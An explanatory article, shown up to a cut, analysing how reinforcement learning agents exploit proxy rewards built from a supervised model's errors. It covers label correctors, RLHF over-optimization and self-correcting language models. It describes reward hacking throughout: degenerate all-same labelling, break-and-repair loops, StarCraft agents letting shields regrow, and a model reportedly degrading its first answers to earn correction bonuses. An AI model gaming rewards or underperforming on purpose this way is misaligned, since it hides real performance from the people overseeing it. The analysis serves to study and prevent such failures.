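# How reinforcement learning exploits rewards built from a supervised model's errors

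## What does it mean to reward an agent for a supervised model's errors?

A supervised model learns to label data from labeled examples, and it gets some labels wrong. One response is to train a second program, called an agent, to find or correct the mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a score for each attempt and gradually does more of whatever scored well. The agent is needed only because nobody has the right answer for every item, so its score has to come from a stand-in, such as a second model, a test, or sometimes the first model itself. The stand-in also makes errors, and the agent can get a high score by exploiting them without improving the labels, and sometimes while making them worse.

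This problem has no settled name and no literature of its own. Researchers have encountered parts of it while cleaning noisy training data, tuning chatbots to human ratings, automatically checking language models' answers, and building curiosity-driven agents. These areas of work share a few terms, most from machine learning and one from monetary economics.

### Labels and label errors

Supervised learning trains a model on pairs of an input, such as a scanned page, and a label, such as "invoice". A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels, in the hope that the outputs will also be right for new pages. A label error is a label that differs from the true one. It can occur in the training labels supplied by people or archives, or in the labels the model produces.

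Errors in supplied labels are common even in standard benchmarks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. Recent counts on single datasets are higher. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a human relabelling of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of a document-classification benchmark. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong overall, but the rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters.

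Models learn these errors. The best reported model on that benchmark agrees with the supplied labels 98.8% of the time. If the test pages have roughly the same share of wrong labels as the whole collection, the model must be reproducing the wrong label on at least nine pages in a hundred. It probably does this partly by copying labels from matching training pages, since Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

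### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than from right answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment and uses a policy to choose its actions. The policy is a rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, usually by assigning a probability to each option. The reward is a number the agent receives after it acts.

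An agent that corrects labels is trained in a loop. Its policy receives an item and the label that the supervised model gave it, then outputs either the same label or a different one. The output receives a score, and a learning algorithm changes the policy slightly to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The loop then repeats with another item. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training detectors of unsupported claims, uses a common version of this update. The policy produces several outputs for the same input, and the algorithm compares their scores and makes the outputs that score higher than the others in their group more probable.

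The reinforcement learning algorithm receives only the score, so a point awarded by mistake changes the policy as much as a point awarded for a real correction. Training also changes which outputs the policy produces for the scorer to assess. A scoring mistake that almost never occurred at the start can therefore occur constantly by the end.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which Marilyn Strathern made popular. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate the law with an office-cleaning robot. The amount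 of bleach the robot uses may normally track how much cleaning it does, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four kinds of failure. In regressional failure, selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. In extremal failure, hard selection leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. In causal failure, acting on the system breaks the causal link between measure and goal. In adversarial failure, an agent with different aims exploits the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome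 depends on how the largest gaps between measure and goal are distributed.

Reward hacking is a form of Goodhart's law in which a reinforcement learning agent gains reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. Amodei and colleagues give two more examples with the same robot. It may close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up. Both examples have close parallels in label correction.

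Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Let T(π) be the average reward that a policy π would earn under the designer's real goal, and P(π) the average reward it earns under the substitute used in training. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

P(π₂) > P(π₁) but T(π₂) < T(π₁).

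In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. Suppose the substitute reward counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its substitute reward rises from 0 to 1, which looks like progress in training, but its true reward falls from 2 to 1. The pair of rewards is hackable because such a reversal is possible. If the substitute counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen is left out.

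That second case offers limited reassurance because it assumes that the robot follows one fixed plan. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose among actions at random, a reversal always exists unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy the same way. The proof does not show how likely a particular training run is to produce one.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) distinguishes "reward gaming", in which an agent exploits a reward function that rewards the wrong thing, from "reward tampering", in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Most of the failures in label correction are gaming. The distinction is less clear when the agent's own changes alter the data or the model that produces its score.

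### The parts of the problem

Each item has a *true label*, which may be unknown. The *labeller* is the supervised model, and it gives the item a label that may be wrong. The *corrector* is the agent, which receives the item and the labeller's label and either keeps the label or changes it. The *judge* is whatever computes the corrector's reward, such as a model, a set of software tests, or a list of trusted answers.

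The designer wants more labels to be right, so the *true reward* is the number of right labels. The corrector trains on the judge's score, which is the *proxy reward*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the true reward minus the proxy reward the "proxy gap". The judge makes a *false approval* when it rewards a wrong output and a *false rejection* when it doesn't reward a right one. A false rejection fails to reinforce a right output, whereas a false approval trains the corrector to produce more wrong ones.

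Some agents only look for the labeller's errors and don't correct them. The setup has the same parts for these agents, except that the true reward is the number of real and useful errors they find.

### Four ways to build the reward

The most direct reward compares each correction with a *gold label*, meaning a label from a source that the designer trusts more than the labeller or any other judge. The corrector earns a point when its answer matches. But gold labels can also be wrong, and a wrong gold label rewards a wrong answer. These mistakes are concentrated among the items that models appear to get wrong. When Guo took the ImageNet images that all 66 of a set of classifiers got wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong, against 11.1% overall. Guo used the classifiers only as filters and gave them no reward, but any agent that searches for items where a model and the gold label disagree would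 face the same problem. Relabelling doesn't settle every case, since two human relabellings of ImageNet agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

Gold labels are expensive, so many designers train a model as a judge instead. The judge predicts whether a correction is right, or how highly a person would rate it, and it can score any number of items cheaply. But the corrector can learn to produce wrong corrections that the judge approves.

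A third kind of reward is based on how the corrected labels affect a model trained on them, rather than on the individual labels. The designer trains a model on the corrected data, measures its performance on a separate validation set, and rewards the corrector according to the change. Qin, Xu and Wang (2018), in *Robust Distant Supervision Relation Extraction via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a reward for labels on sentences, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning*, built one for labels on news articles. Because retraining a model after every action is slow, *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (2025) relies mainly on the change in a smaller model's validation loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the held-out data. The corrector can earn this kind of reward with any change that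 improves the validation result, whether or not the altered labels are correct.

Finally, the reward can be the size of the labeller's error, which suits agents that look for weaknesses. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents by rewarding them with a model's error in predicting what they would observe next. An agent can exploit this kind of reward by seeking out errors from which nobody can learn anything, or by producing errors itself. In Yang and colleagues' system, one model earned reward for writing false claims that a detector failed to catch. A common shortcut was to write a true claim. The detector correctly raised no alarm, but the reward counted that as a miss.

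### When the labeller is also the judge

In one important case, the labeller and the judge are the same model. Training a chatbot from human feedback usually has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a supervised model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Then the chatbot trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's predictions. The reward model is the labeller because it gives each answer a predicted rating, and it is also the judge because that rating is the chatbot's reward. The chatbot is therefore trained to maximise the labeller's ratings rather than correct them, and it gets excess reward for any answer the labeller overrates.

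In the usual form, which Wang and colleagues set out, training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current policy π has moved from its starting point π₀, and the constant β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the chatbot near the kinds of answer that it gave before this training began. It does nothing to make the scores more accurate.

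Leike and colleagues present results from Atari video game experiments in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose during training, while its actual game score fell sharply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it "over-optimization" when the true objective first improves and then gets worse as training on the proxy continues.

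### A running example

Suppose a model, the labeller, has labelled 1,000 items and got 100 wrong. That is close to the error rates in ImageNet and the tobacco papers, although the errors there are in the supplied labels. A corrector then goes through the items and can change or keep each label. A *right change* replaces a wrong label with the true one. Any other change is a *wrong change*, whether it replaces one of the 900 correct labels or swaps one wrong label for another.

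A judge reviews each change and approves 95% of right changes and 5% of wrong ones. The corrector earns one point for each approval and nothing otherwise. The true reward is the number of right labels at the end. There are 900 right labels before the corrector starts, and there cannot be more than 1,000.

A judge that approves 5% of wrong changes is good by most standards, but that figure is an average over all kinds of wrong changes. The judge might approve one in twenty of each kind, or it might approve every wrong change of one kind and reject nearly all the others.

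## How do label-correcting agents work, and what does their reward measure?

A judge as accurate as the one in the running example would be hard to find, and anyone who had one could nearly label the data with it. Designers of label-correcting agents usually use a proxy that is easier to obtain, such as agreement between similar items.

RLNLC (Reinforcement Learning for Noisy Label Correction) is the most literal of these agents. In *Learning to Clean*, Heidari, Zhang and Guo (2025) built it to repair image datasets with many wrong labels, so that a classifier trained on the repaired labels does better. The agent never sees a true label, and its reward depends on a model that learned from the same faulty labels the agent is supposed to fix.

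### How RLNLC changes a label

Heidari and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier on the dataset without correcting its errors. They keep the part of the network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which are similar for similar images. This part becomes the policy and keeps changing during reinforcement learning. A second network, also trained on the original labels, stays frozen and supplies the features for the reward.

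At each step, the state is the whole dataset with its current labels. The action is a set of simultaneous choices, one per image, to change the label or leave it. Each training run starts from the given labels with a few changed at random, so that the agent encounters more varied situations.

To decide whether to change an image's label, the policy finds the image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space and averages their labels, giving closer neighbours more weight. Suppose an image is labelled "cat" and its neighbours' average is 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% fox. The probability of changing the label is the total share of all classes with larger shares than the current label, divided by that total plus the current label's own share. Here that is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If "cat" had the largest share, the probability would be zero. When the policy changes a label, it replaces it with the neighbours'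 full average, so this image's new label would be a mix of all three classes.

The agent thus never picks a class. Training adjusts only the features, which determine the neighbours and their weights. A separate network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the policy trains on that estimate.

### Agreement with neighbours as a reward

The reward has two terms. The label consistency term, R_LCR, compares every image's label with the average label of its neighbours in the frozen features. It is the negative of the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, so it equals zero when every label matches its neighbours and falls as disagreement grows. The noisy label alignment term, R_NLA, makes a similar comparison between the labels that the agent has just changed and those of neighbours that it left alone. Heidari and colleagues call the unchanged labels "clean"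 because the agent kept them, although nobody has checked them.

The combined reward is

exp(R_LCR + λ · R_NLA),

with λ set to 0.5 in the main experiments. Neither term can rise above zero, so the reward cannot exceed 1.

This measures whether images with similar features in a network trained on the noisy labels carry the same label. Agreement is good evidence that the labels are correct only if neighbours usually belong to the same true class. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) formalises this assumption as the condition that an image and its k nearest neighbours all share a true class with probability at least 1 − δ. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that the condition gets harder to meet as k grows, and that a vote among neighbours gives the wrong answer when their own labels are corrupted.

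The arrangement of the errors therefore matters as much as their number. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) distinguishes noise spread at random through a dataset from noise concentrated in one region, and finds that the resistance of both nearest-neighbour votes and neural networks depends on this concentration. In the running example, 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered, correct neighbours outvote most of them. If the mislabelled images form one tight group and share the same wrong label, each has the same label as its ten neighbours. The consistency term then detects no errors, and RLNLC's probability of changing any of those labels is zero.

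### How well RLNLC performs

Most of the tests use labels that researchers deliberately corrupted. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. In the main tests, the noise depends on the image, and between 20% and 50% of the training labels are wrong. Animal-10N and Food-101N contain errors that arose naturally. The table gives percentage accuracy on separate test images. "Plain training" means training on the noisy labels without correcting them.

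| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Plain training | Best rival | RLNLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 75.8 | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 39.4 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 30.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 14.4 | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Animal-10N, about 8% | 79.4 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Food-101N, about 20% | 81.6 | 87.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 90%, random | 16.8 | 75.4 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 90%, random | 3.5 | 31.0 | 44.2 |

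RLNLC beats the next-best method by about one to two points, except at 90% random noise, where its lead is much larger. But the comparison at 90% leaves out SSR, which comes closest to RLNLC in all the other CIFAR tests.

Because the noise was artificial, Heidari and colleagues still had the original labels and could count how many the agent got right. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, 90% were right after ten correction steps. On CIFAR-100, around 90% were right at the lower noise levels and more than 79% at the higher ones. In these tests the true reward rose a great deal, so agreement with neighbours was a useful proxy for it.

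Heidari and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and measured test accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Version | 20% wrong | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLNLC | 80.5 | 80.1 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 74.7 |
| Without the alignment term | 78.4 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Without the consistency term | 79.3 | 78.5 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 73.9 |
| Without random changes at the start | 79.9 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 73.1 |
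| Reward computed in the policy's own features | 78.4 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 73.8 |

The last row is the most relevant to reward hacking. In that version, the policy's features also define the neighbours used for scoring, so training can raise the reward by changing which images are neighbours instead of improving the labels. Accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 3.3 points. Heidari and colleagues conclude that stable training needs separate networks for the policy and the reward. The drop is consistent with the agent exploiting its own features, but accuracy figures alone aren't enough to rule out ordinary instability.

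The ablations lack a more basic comparison, a variant that applies the neighbour rule without reinforcement learning. That rule already moves labels towards the local majority, so it might account for much of the improvement by itself. The ablations show that changing the reward changes the results by a few points, but they don't show how much the agent gains from having a reward at all.

Accuracy also fell when training runs were too long. With half the labels wrong on CIFAR-100, it improved as runs went from 1 to 10 steps, then declined at 25. Heidari and colleagues suggest that the decline came from overfitting to the noise, or from "label drift" caused by too much refinement. They plotted accuracy rather than reward, so it is unclear whether the reward was still rising while the labels got worse.

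### Giving every image the same label

An agent that labels every image "cat" gets the highest possible reward. Every label then equals the average of its neighbours' labels in any feature space, so both terms in the formula are zero and the reward is exp(0) = 1.

Correct labels can earn a reward below 1. Suppose every label is right, but 20% of the images have one neighbour in ten from another class, as happens where two classes look alike. Suppose also that all neighbours have equal weight and λ is 0. (Equal weights are close to the real ones, since a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 1.0 gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one at 0.9.) For each image in that 20%, the true class has a 0.9 share of the neighbours, so the divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The divergence is 0 for the other images, so the mean is 0.2 × 0.105 ≈ 0.021 and the reward is exp(−0.021) ≈ 0.98.

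If the 1,000 items of the running example came from ten equally common classes, changing every label from the correct one to "cat" would raise the proxy reward from 0.98 to 1 and cut the number of correct labels from 1,000 to 100. The critic could not detect the difference either, because its only input is a histogram of how well individual images agree with their neighbours, and an all-cat dataset puts every image in the top bin.

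This is arithmetic on the published formula. No experiment has reported RLNLC doing it, and the label counts on CIFAR show that it didn't happen there. RLNLC's policy can only replace a label with its neighbours' average, and it keeps a label that already leads among the neighbours, so it can hardly change labels in the interior of a large, consistently labelled class. Each training run also begins near the given labels and lasts ten steps. Training adjusts only the features, so the policy has no parameter that would make it label everything "cat".

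None of these protections comes from the reward. If the policy had an ordinary output layer that could assign any class to any image, only the starting labels would still protect against the uniform labelling. They would help somewhat, because changing the label of a single image in the middle of a consistent class lowers the reward. But a network with shared parameters can change thousands of labels in one update and skip the intermediate stages where the reward is lower. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the rewards are hackable if the available policies include one that produces the uniform labelling and one that produces the true labels.

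Research on clustering, which sorts images into groups without labels, suggests that the danger is real for freer policies. In *SCAN*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020) trained a network to put each image in the same group as its nearest neighbours, an objective very close to RLNLC's consistency term. The network could assign any image to any group, and they added a term that spreads images evenly across groups to stop them all from landing in one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022) ranks this single-group solution among the field's most noteworthy concerns.

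Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, found the same flaw in DeepCluster, an earlier and successful system. DeepCluster alternates between grouping images by their features and training the features to predict the groups. Putting all images in one group with identical features would be optimal for both steps. DeepCluster avoids this by keeping the features fixed while it forms groups and the groups fixed while it trains the features. Similarly, RLNLC's objective permits a bad optimum, but its procedure steers it away from that optimum.

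Asano and colleagues' remedy is to require groups of equal size. According to the survey, this works on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 because their classes happen to be balanced, but most real datasets are not, and forcing equal sizes on them damages the result. A label corrector also has the original labels, so it could keep each class near its original share, though that helps only if the errors have not distorted the shares. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) uses agreement among a language model's own answers to replace suspect labels. When agreement was used as a reward in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model learned to answer 0 regardless of the problem.

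### Rewarding a classifier's score

Qin, Xu and Wang's 2018 system is one of the validation-based designs described earlier. It works on sentences from *The New York Times* that a program had labelled using Freebase, a database of facts. If Freebase linked two names by a relation, the program labelled every sentence containing both names with that relation. A sentence quoting the political analyst Sami Moubayed about Syria was therefore labelled "place of birth".

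Qin and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of ten relations. The agent reads the sentences labelled with its relation and decides which to keep. The rejected sentences become negative examples, and a new classifier trains on the relabelled data. The reward is proportional to the change in the classifier's F1 score from one round to the next. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the positive examples it finds.

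The validation sentences used to compute F1 come from the same noisy source, and the current agent filters them too before the classifier is scored. The agent therefore alters both the training data and the labels used for scoring, so it could raise F1 without any change in the classifier. Suppose the validation set has 100 positive sentences, and the classifier finds 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If the agent relabels ten of the missed sentences as negative, recall becomes 80 out of 90 and F1 rises to 0.84. The gain is the same whether the ten original labels were right or wrong.

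An agent could earn reward this way by keeping only sentences with obvious wording, since a classifier trained on them would easily recognise the same wording in the filtered validation set. Qin and colleagues report no such behaviour. They cap the number of sentences the agent may remove in each round, so it can't succeed simply by removing more. This limits the effect, but the agent still chooses which sentences to remove.

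F1 rose for nine of the ten relations after cleaning, in one case from 88.1 to 95.2. On the standard held-out test, four existing systems trained on the cleaned data improved much less. Their area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by between 0.008 and 0.014. Even this test is a weak check, because its labels also came from Freebase. Gao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Manual Evaluation Matters*, had people label 9,744 of the test sentences, mostly ones that Freebase or a model had marked as expressing a relation. They found that about 53% of the name pairs had wrong labels, and that human labels can lead to very different conclusions about which systems work best. A modest gain against the original labels is therefore poor evidence that the agent removed the right sentences.

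### Rewarding labels that train the model in a familiar direction

A reward can also use a small set of trusted labels without comparing any new label with them directly. In *Gradient Imitation Reinforcement Learning for General Low-Resource Information Extraction*, Hu, Meng and colleagues (2022) start with a few hand-labelled sentences and many unlabelled ones. A model trained on the labelled sentences assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to the rest. Reinforcement learning then improves the same model, so it both assigns the labels and corrects them.

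Hu and colleagues compute the reward from two gradients, where a gradient is the direction in which training on an example would push the model's parameters. One is the average gradient over the trusted sentences, and the other is the gradient for a new sentence with its pseudo-label. The reward is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. This assumes that training on a correct pseudo-label changes the model in much the same way as training on the trusted labels does.

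But the gradient from a wrong label can also point in a similar direction to the trusted sentences' average gradient, and the gradient from a correct label may point elsewhere if the sentence is unusual. The model has already trained on the trusted sentences, so their average gradient is probably small. Cosine similarity ignores size and compares only direction, and the direction of this average may depend mostly on the few trusted sentences that the model still fits badly.

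The standard also shifts during training, because any pseudo-labelled sentence that scores above 0.5 joins the trusted set and its gradient enters the average. In one of the smallest tests, the trusted set starts with 95 sentences, five for each of 19 relations, while the unlabelled pool has about 3,600. Once 95 pseudo-labelled sentences have joined, half of the reference comes from the model's own labels. A wrong label that enters the set makes similar mistakes score better. Hu and colleagues still report better results than strong baselines on seven datasets, so the drift did not cancel the benefit in their tests.

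### Rewarding agreement with a known answer

Agents that proofread microscope images avoid most of these problems because they train on images for which the right answer is known. To map the connections between brain cells, researchers divide electron-microscope images into regions, one for each cell. Automatic methods often merge separate cells into one region or split a single cell into several. *RLCorrector* (Nguyen, Jang and colleagues, 2021) trains four cooperating agents to fix these mistakes. One finds a faulty patch, another chooses the type of repair, and the other two split or merge regions.

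The reward comes from the CREMI score, an error measure from a 2016 competition, which compares a segmentation with a reference version. During training, the system also has a list of the patches that contain errors. Usually, an action that lowers the error score earns 1 point plus the fraction by which the score fell, and an action that does not lower it loses 1 point. The agent that looks for faulty patches earns 2 points for stopping correctly and loses 2 for stopping incorrectly.

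With this reward, an agent can't score well by labelling everything alike. Merging all the cells into one region would agree perfectly with any neighbour but score badly against the reference. On the test images with the worst initial segmentation, the average error score fell from 1.429 to 0.208, compared with 0.535 for an earlier automatic method. Nguyen and colleagues still found cases where false corrections created new errors.

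Training the agents requires annotated images, and each of the three image sets supplied 92 fully annotated slices. On tissue without a reference, nothing measures whether the agents' corrections are right, so the system relies on the new errors resembling those in the training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Instance Segmentation with high Level Priors* (Hilt, 2023) avoids annotated images by rewarding a segmentation agent when its objects conform to preset rules about shape and appearance. This reward is again a proxy for accuracy, since a wrong outline that satisfies the rules gets the same reward as a right one.

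Nguyen and colleagues' agents earn points for each correction rather than for the finished image. Even with a reference segmentation, their total reward therefore depends partly on how many errors there are to correct.

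## When does the reward pay an agent to cause or seek errors?

An agent that earns points for each correction can earn more by creating errors to correct, if it can do so with little effort. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that makes messes so it can clean them up. A label corrector doesn't have to find a way to create errors, as the robot does, because its job is already to change labels. Whether breaking labels increases its reward depends on how the designer counts corrections.

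### Paying for each approved change

The judge in the running example approves 95% of right changes and 5% of wrong ones, and each approval earns the corrector one point. A corrector that fixes only the 100 wrong labels earns 100 × 0.95 = 95 points on average. If it also makes the 900 correct labels wrong, the judge approves 5% of those changes, which adds 900 × 0.05 = 45 points on average and raises the total by almost half, to 140.

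The designer could limit the damage by undoing every change that the judge rejects. Five of the original errors would then remain and 45 correct labels would become wrong, leaving 50 wrong labels in the data. The careful corrector would leave only five wrong labels but would still earn fewer points (95 against 140).

Penalizing rejected changes reverses the ranking. If each rejection subtracts one point, a wrong change earns 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 points on average, so the 900 extra changes lose the corrector 810 points. The careful corrector earns 95 − 5 = 90 points. A much smaller penalty would be enough here, since a wrong change loses points on average once the penalty exceeds 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

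The penalty for rejections also determines how sure the corrector has to be before making a change. At one point per rejection, a change raises the expected reward only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. At three points, it has to be about 78% likely to be right, so the corrector would leave many real errors alone. These calculations assume that the judge's 5% error rate applies to every kind of wrong change. If the judge approves all wrong changes of one kind, the penalty can't deter them because it never applies.

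A corrector that can revisit labels can also earn reward by changing a correct label to a wrong one and later changing it back. The first change earns 0.05 points on average and the second earns 0.95, so each round trip earns one point and leaves the label as it was. With a penalty of c points per rejection, the round trip earns 1 − c. A penalty of 0.1 would therefore stop the corrector from changing every label once, but each round trip would still earn 0.9. The gain disappears only when the penalty reaches one point.

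Agents do learn loops like this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour in trained systems, describes one from the strategy game StarCraft II. A benchmark rewarded teams of agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shields. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regrow their shields over time. Because the reward counted shield losses without subtracting recovery, agents that could have killed these units let their shields recover and then damaged them again.

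### Paying for the net fall in error

The obvious repair is to count the rises as well. Let E(t) be the number of wrong labels after t changes, and let the reward for the next change be E(t) − E(t+1). Fixing a label earns one point and breaking one costs a point. Over T changes, the rewards add up to

[E(0) − E(1)] + [E(1) − E(2)] + … + [E(T−1) − E(T)] = E(0) − E(T).

Each intermediate count is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total depends only on the first and last counts, so the corrector can't increase it by introducing errors and then fixing them.

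The table applies four reward rules to the running example. The first two use the judge's approvals, so their figures are averages. The other two assume that the designer can count wrong labels exactly.

| Payment rule | Fix the 100 errors | Change all 1,000 labels | Break one label and repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per approval | 95 | 140 | +1 |
| +1 per approval, −1 per rejection | 90 | −720 | 0 |
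| Every fall in error, rises ignored | 100 | 100 | +1 |
| Net fall in error | 100 | −800 | 0 |

If the reward ignores the rises, as the StarCraft reward did, an agent earns exactly as much reward for damaging the dataset as for repairing it, and it can also earn reward from the loops.

The cancellation is the idea behind potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Shaping means adding a bonus to the reward in order to guide an agent towards a goal it would otherwise rarely reach. Ng and colleagues give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay a bonus of

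γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over T moves the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best, and that for any other form there is some task in which it does. If the potential is minus the number of wrong labels and γ is 1, the bonus is the net fall in error.

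Their theorem covers a bonus added to a reward that is already correct. In the label example, the net fall in errors is the entire reward, and it works because the designer cares about the final number of errors.

Counting E(t) exactly requires the true labels, so in practice a judge has to estimate it. The estimates cancel in the same way if the score at the end of each step is reused as the starting score for the next. Loops then earn no net reward, even if the judge makes mistakes. But the last estimate does not cancel, so a corrector can still gain reward by finishing with labels that the judge overrates.

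Some active learning systems, which choose the unlabelled items a person should label next, use a reward of this type. *Image Classification with Deep Reinforcement Active Learning* (Jiu, Song and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent to make this choice and rewarded it with the change in the classifier's accuracy over each round. Apart from a slight discount, these rewards add up to the total gain in accuracy. Every run starts with 1,000 randomly chosen images, so the agent can't increase the gain by starting from a worse classifier. With 7,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for random selection and 70.4% for a rule that picks the images with the least certain classifications.

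Jiu and colleagues report no exploitation, but they don't say which images they used to measure accuracy during training. If those included images the agent selected, the agent could raise the measured accuracy, and so its reward, by selecting easy ones.

### When the agent sets its own starting point

The reward E(0) − E(T) increases when the final error E(T) falls, but it increases just as much when the starting error E(0) rises. A corrector that receives someone else's labels can't change E(0), but a model that corrects its own answers can increase its reward by making its first answers worse.

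Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, built such a system, called SCoRe. A language model answers a mathematics or programming problem, reads an instruction that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. The labeller and the corrector are thus the same model. In training, an automatic check gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Call the two scores r₁ and r₂. The second answer also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), with α set to 10, so the rewards for the pair add up to

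r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 + α)r₂ + (1 − α)r₁.

With α at 10, a model that answers correctly both times receives a total reward of 2, while one that answers incorrectly and then correctly receives 11. The first answer has a weight of −9, so getting it right lowers the total.

If the learning algorithm credited both answers with this total, it would train the model to begin with a mistake. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each answer only with its own immediate reward. The first answer earns only r₁, so the model gains nothing by getting it wrong. When the model writes its second answer, r₁ can no longer change, and the bonus only widens the gap in reward between a right and a wrong second answer. An earlier stage of training also penalises the model for moving its first answers away from those of the original model.

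Kumar and colleagues were mainly worried about a different failure, in which the model gives its best answer first and then leaves it alone. They designed the early stage and the bonus to prevent that. They don't claim the protection against deliberate first mistakes, which follows from the arithmetic. They also tried a variant that credited the first answer with 80% of the second answer's reward, and the model again stopped correcting itself. The weight on the first answer in this variant is 1 − 0.8α. That run used an α of 1, which gives a weight of +0.2, so the exploit couldn't have appeared. An α of 10 would give a weight of −7.

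The results show little sign of sabotage. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on first answers and from 41.4% to 64.4% on second answers. Without the bonus, accuracy was the same on first answers and 62.6% on second answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on first answers, a difference of two problems, and rose from 56.7% to 64.6% on second answers.

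Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge whether the argument is right, and then give a final answer. They reward the model for correcting a flawed first answer. They report observing a model exploit this by degrading its first answers so that there was always something to correct, but give no figures.

The reward Abbasloo and Cheng eventually used gives a model little to gain from a deliberate mistake. A correct first answer earns 1, a correct ruling 0.4 and a correct final answer 1, for a total of 2.4. If the first answer and the counterargument were both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2, because the model has to find a new solution. With 0.4 for the ruling, that route also totals 2.4. A deliberate mistake can therefore at best match the total for being correct throughout, and it rarely does,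 since the trained models reached the right answer only about 4% of the time when both earlier answers were wrong. Average first-answer accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for one base model and from 27.0% to 36.9% for another. Abbasloo and Cheng also trained their own version of SCoRe with α at 10, and its first answers improved on both base models.

### Paying critics to report faults

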